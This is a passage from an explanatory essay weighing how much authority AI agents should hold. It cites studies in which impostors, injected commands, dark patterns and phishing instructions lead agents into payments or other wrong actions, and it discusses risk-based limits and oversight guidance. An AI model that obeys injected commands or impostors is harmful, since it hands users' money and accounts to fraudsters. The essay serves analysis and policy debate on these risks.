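One reply is that better instructions can fix this. A safety prompt cut the impostors' success rate against GPT-5.4 from 18.1% to 0.6%, or one task in 160. But when the impostors added injected commands to their messages, they succeeded 45.0% of the time despite the prompt. A low success rate also doesn't show that an agent handles genuine bills correctly, because an agent that refused every payment would score 0%.

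A stronger reply is to limit what the agent can do rather than how it reasons. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) responds directly to Mitchell and colleagues. It calls their concerns genuine but defends agents that work within a delegated scope, hold authenticated credentials and owe their users a duty of loyalty. For example, a spending cap in the bank's software limits the loss however persuasive the impostor is. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because an agent confined in this way isn't fully autonomous in Mitchell's sense. But the cap also stops the payment when a relative really does need surgery.

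### The same weakness in every copy

Mitchell and colleagues also point out that products inherit the flaws of the model they are built on. If thousands of companies use the same model, a trick that works on one may work on all of them, which is less likely with human clerks because they differ from one another. This is an argument against giving one model the same authority everywhere.

Suppose 1,000 clerks each have an independent 1% chance of believing a certain story. A fraudster who tries it on all of them will fool about 10 and almost never more than 25. Now suppose 1,000 copies of a model replace the clerks, and the story has a 1% chance of fooling that model. The expected number of successes is still 10, but the fraudster will fool either none of the copies or all 1,000. Real copies fall between these two cases because their instructions differ and their answers vary by chance.

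The average loss is therefore the same, and the argument depends on whether many losses at once are worse than the same number spread over years. They often are; for example, a bank that can refund ten customers a month might not survive refunding every customer in one night.

Shared weaknesses also have an advantage, because one repair can reach every copy. Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers, but no company can retrain 1,000 clerks overnight. Variety among clerks also protects a company less than it seems to, because a fraudster can keep calling until someone gullible answers. And people who follow the same bad procedure share its weakness. Lee, Kaiser and colleagues found in *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps* that all five US prepaid phone carriers they tested used identity checks that attackers could easily defeat.

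### How often impostors fool people

In that study, the Princeton researchers asked five carriers to move a customer's number to a new SIM card, as a thief would to receive the victim's login codes. They succeeded in all ten attempts at each of AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile, according to Android Central's *Princeton researchers find some carriers will help criminals steal your SIM*. Some employees guided the caller to the right answers or ignored wrong ones. Across all five carriers, about 80% of attempts succeeded. According to Princeton University, US regulators cited the research when they adopted stricter rules in November 2023.

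The cleaning-products company Clorox blames a similar failure for a cyberattack in August 2023. It is suing Cognizant, which ran its help desk, for $380 million, according to SecurityWeek's *Clorox Sues Cognizant for $380 Million Over 2023 Hack*. Clorox alleges that a hacker phoned to ask for access and the employee who answered reset two passwords without checking the caller's identity. Clorox's written procedure required a verification tool or, failing that, the name of the caller's manager, The Record reported. Cognizant says Clorox hired it only for limited help-desk work, not for cybersecurity, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

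These cases show that having a human on the phone doesn't guarantee safety, but they don't give a general rate to compare with a model's. Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impostors in 2025, according to a Federal Trade Commission figure cited by He and colleagues, but nobody counts the impostors' calls that failed.

Experiments that put people and agents in the same situation give mixed results. Two of them used dark patterns, web designs that steer visitors into choices they didn't intend. In *DECEPTICON* (2025), these designs worked on people 31.0% of the time on generated sites and 33.4% on real ones, compared with over 70% for agents. In *SusBench* (2025), five agents and 29 people avoided them about equally often. A study with so few people could miss a modest difference, but probably not one as large as DECEPTICON's. The two studies used different designs and agents, so neither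 settles whether agents are easier to steer than people.

*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) compares people, who fall for roughly 9% to 20% of simulated phishing emails, with email agents, which can fail more than 97% of the time. This comparison is less useful than it looks because the 97% figure comes from instructions chosen to make the agents fail. A fair comparison would be with an employee whose manager had given them the worst possible advice.

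Scale is therefore the clearer difference between models and people, since the evidence doesn't show that models are always easier to fool per attempt. Suppose a fraudster can make 48 ten-minute calls to a human help desk in an eight-hour day and succeeds in 20% of them, gaining access to about ten accounts. A script that holds one-minute conversations with a support model can make 1,440 attempts in 24 hours. At a success rate of 1%, it gets about 14 accounts, although the model is 20 times harder to fool. The script could also hold hundreds of conversations at once. If the company limits the number of attempts, most of this advantage disappears and the success rate per attempt matters again.

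People also have better ways to check a story. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes two agents that correctly rejected an impostor who claimed that an account had been compromised. But they checked the claim by asking that same account for confirmation, which would have been useless if the account really had been compromised. A suspicious employee could have asked the account's owner in person.

### Who answers for a mistake

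One argument for limits is that someone must be accountable for a harmful decision. When several agents plan, look things up and act, it can be impossible to tell which of them, or whose design choice, caused the harm. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of a wrong payment made by a chain of agents with fragmented logs. On this argument, a person should make any decision that nobody could otherwise trace.

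An early Canadian case suggests that companies can be held liable for what their chatbots tell customers. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told him that travellers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. But the chatbot linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out claims after the trip. Air Canada refused the refund and denied liability for the chatbot's information. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this denial "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

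The tribunal didn't need to know how the chatbot had produced its answer. Air Canada never explained what kind of system the chatbot was, so it may not have been a language model. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind courts, but its reasoning that a company should be responsible for the information its software gives customers applies easily to newer systems.

Liability of this kind works best when the victim notices the mistake, can prove it, and money can repair the harm. Moffatt had a screenshot and a receipt. The metalwork museum that lost its federal grant didn't know a model had judged it, and no payment makes a leaked private letter secret again. But keeping a human in charge doesn't guarantee clear responsibility either, as the dispute between Clorox and Cognizant shows.

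### Lost skills and decisions owed to people

One argument for limiting a model's authority is that it keeps people in practice. If a model takes over the routine cases, the people who are supposed to correct it, or replace it when it breaks down, gradually lose the ability to do so. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists this loss of skill among the slower harms of autonomy, and IMDA warns that it can threaten an organization's ability to keep operating.

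Many limits on models don't preserve people's skills. A clerk who only approves letters written by a model gets no practice at writing them. To preserve the skill, an organization would have to reserve some whole cases for people and accept that they may be slower or less accurate. Not every skill is worth that. The JAMA essay on supervising medical AI drew the opposite conclusion from the same premise, treating doctors' fading skills as a reason to doubt the value of their supervision.

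Another objection would apply even if models never made mistakes. Adewumi and colleagues report that Heyns (2017) took "meaningful human control", an idea from the debate over autonomous weapons, and proposed it as a guiding principle for AI in general. One could argue from this principle that sending someone to prison or taking a child from a parent is so grave that the person affected is owed a decision by someone who can understand what it means and take responsibility for it. On this view, a model can't do either, so it shouldn't make such decisions, however accurate it is.

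A defender of automation can answer that a hurried official who signs whatever the model recommends doesn't provide this either. Some people would also prefer the more accurate decision. In private arbitration they can choose it, because both parties must agree to use an AI arbitrator. A criminal defendant has no such choice, so the objection is most persuasive where the state uses force.

### The costs of limits

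People are inconsistent because of mood, hunger and lack of sleep, and their prejudices affect whom they help. If a model makes fewer mistakes than the people it would replace, keeping those people in charge causes avoidable harm. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge some of these human faults but respond that language models are inconsistent too and learn prejudices from human text. Since people and models share these faults, the choice between them depends on how they perform on the same cases. The best systems have already beaten physicians on simulated diagnoses, but nobody has published a comparison for most office decisions.

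Limits can also leave people without help. Mitchell and colleagues themselves mention an agent that could guide a blind person on busy stairs. Suppose 1,000 people need a decision, but staff can handle only 600. If staff make a harmful error in 0.5% of cases and waiting harms 5% of the other 400 people, then errors harm three people and waiting harms 20, for a total of 23. A model that decided all 1,000 cases with twice the staff's error rate would harm ten. Leaving every decision to staff would do less harm only if waiting harmed fewer than 1.75% of those left out.

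Those who favour limits can reply that these aren't the only two options, since staff could take the 600 most difficult cases and leave the rest to the model. The benefit also has to be real, which Utah had yet to show for its prescription trial. But the calculation shows that waiting until a model is safe isn't automatically the cautious option. Waiting harms 20 people and the model harms ten, although the 20 are harder to identify.

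Review is also expensive, and IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every agent's work "impractical at scale." Requiring it everywhere would make many small, useful tasks too expensive to be worthwhile. This is a good argument against checking every output in advance, but a weak one against checking a sample or the few outputs that could do serious damage.

The remaining argument against limits is that models improve faster than rules change. In February 2025, Mitchell and colleagues wrote that technology companies had held back from releasing agents that could make purchases on their own. By the end of 2026, Meta and OpenAI were promoting the idea to consumers. But a company's willingness to release a product doesn't prove the product is safe. Mitchell said in the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Coming Age of Agentic AI* that security and privacy hadn't kept pace with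 the agents' development.

Improvement is also uneven. In the SEA tests, GPT-6 gave in to impostors in only two fewer Chinese tasks than GPT-5.4, although it did much better when the messages also contained injected commands. In DECEPTICON, dark patterns worked better on larger models and on models that reasoned more. A rule that expires when a model passes a relevant test would therefore be less risky than one that expires on a fixed date, because it would not depend on guessing the pace of progress.

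Supporters of limits disagree about whether the limits should be permanent. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) opposes deploying fully autonomous agents in complex settings "at this stage of development." Adewumi and colleagues reject any end date for the limits because some of their arguments, such as the threat to human survival from systems that change their own goals, apply at any time.

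### Matching authority to risk

A middle position between banning models from making decisions and letting them decide freely is that a model's authority should depend on four things: whether someone can undo the action, how much harm a mistake would cause, whether anyone has a reason to manipulate the model, and how well it has performed in tests. These correspond to quantities in the earlier formulas for when review is worthwhile and for repeated attacks.

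Government guidance moved in this direction in 2026. IMDA published its framework in January and updated it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework's risk factors include whether an action can be reversed, how much error is tolerable, whether the agent has access to sensitive data, and its exposure to outside systems. It recommends testing agents before launch, and monitoring how often human reviewers overrule them and how quickly the reviewers respond. This monitoring could reveal reviewers who no longer read what they are asked to check.

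Six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain were stricter in May. In guidance published through the Australian Signals Directorate, they advised organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. They also said that a human should approve any high-impact action in advance, and that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions count as high-impact. Organizations can increase an agent's independence in stages and reduce it again after failures, much as Utah planned to do with prescriptions.

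The agencies' advice is not entirely consistent, since an organization that used agents only for low-risk tasks wouldn't need their rules for high-stakes ones. For moderate stakes, they suggest approval by several agents, which gives little protection if the agents share a weakness, as the vending machine agent and its supervisor did. Their main recommendation is also far from current practice, since any assistant that reads an employee's mail handles sensitive data.

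An example in IMDA's framework shows that a company can apply such tests and still miss something. Dayos, a Singapore-based software company, scored each type of internal IT request by how serious a mistake would be, whether someone could reverse it, and whether human oversight was feasible. Its agent now handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem but an engineer must approve the repair. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. Replacing the old system saved $121,000 a year in licence fees.

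Dayos put password resets in the first group, rating them low in severity and fully reversible. But Clorox's lawsuit and the Instagram takeovers both began with password resets. A company can reverse a reset in seconds, but not what an intruder reads or steals in the meantime. Dayos may well verify its employees' identities separately, in which case the risk is small. Still, none of its three questions covers whether someone might want to deceive the agent, so it needs a separate question about exposure to attackers.

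### What the four tests leave open

The tests are easy to apply when they agree, as when they allow a model to reschedule a meeting or bar it from controlling a missile launcher, but they are less helpful when they conflict. For example, a small hospital at night may have a patient with a possible blood clot in the lungs and no specialist on duty. The treatment is risky and the stakes are high, which favours leaving the decision to the doctor on duty. If the model has diagnosed such cases better than that doctor in testing, its performance favours letting it decide. Neither government document gives weights for settling such a conflict.

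Measured performance also needs a standard of comparison. A model could be worse than the best specialist, better than the average doctor and much better than no doctor at all. A patient with good insurance and one with no access to care could reasonably want different standards. No one can measure how well a model will resist attacks that haven't been invented yet, either.

The tests also don't measure whether people owe it to one another to make certain decisions themselves. Someone who believes that a parent is entitled to have a human judge decide a custody case won't change their mind when a model's accuracy rises from 98% to 99.9%, while someone who cares only about the number of wrong decisions will want the model as soon as it does better than the judge. With more testing, both could learn how many children each choice would send to the wrong home, accept the same figures, and still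 disagree about who should decide.
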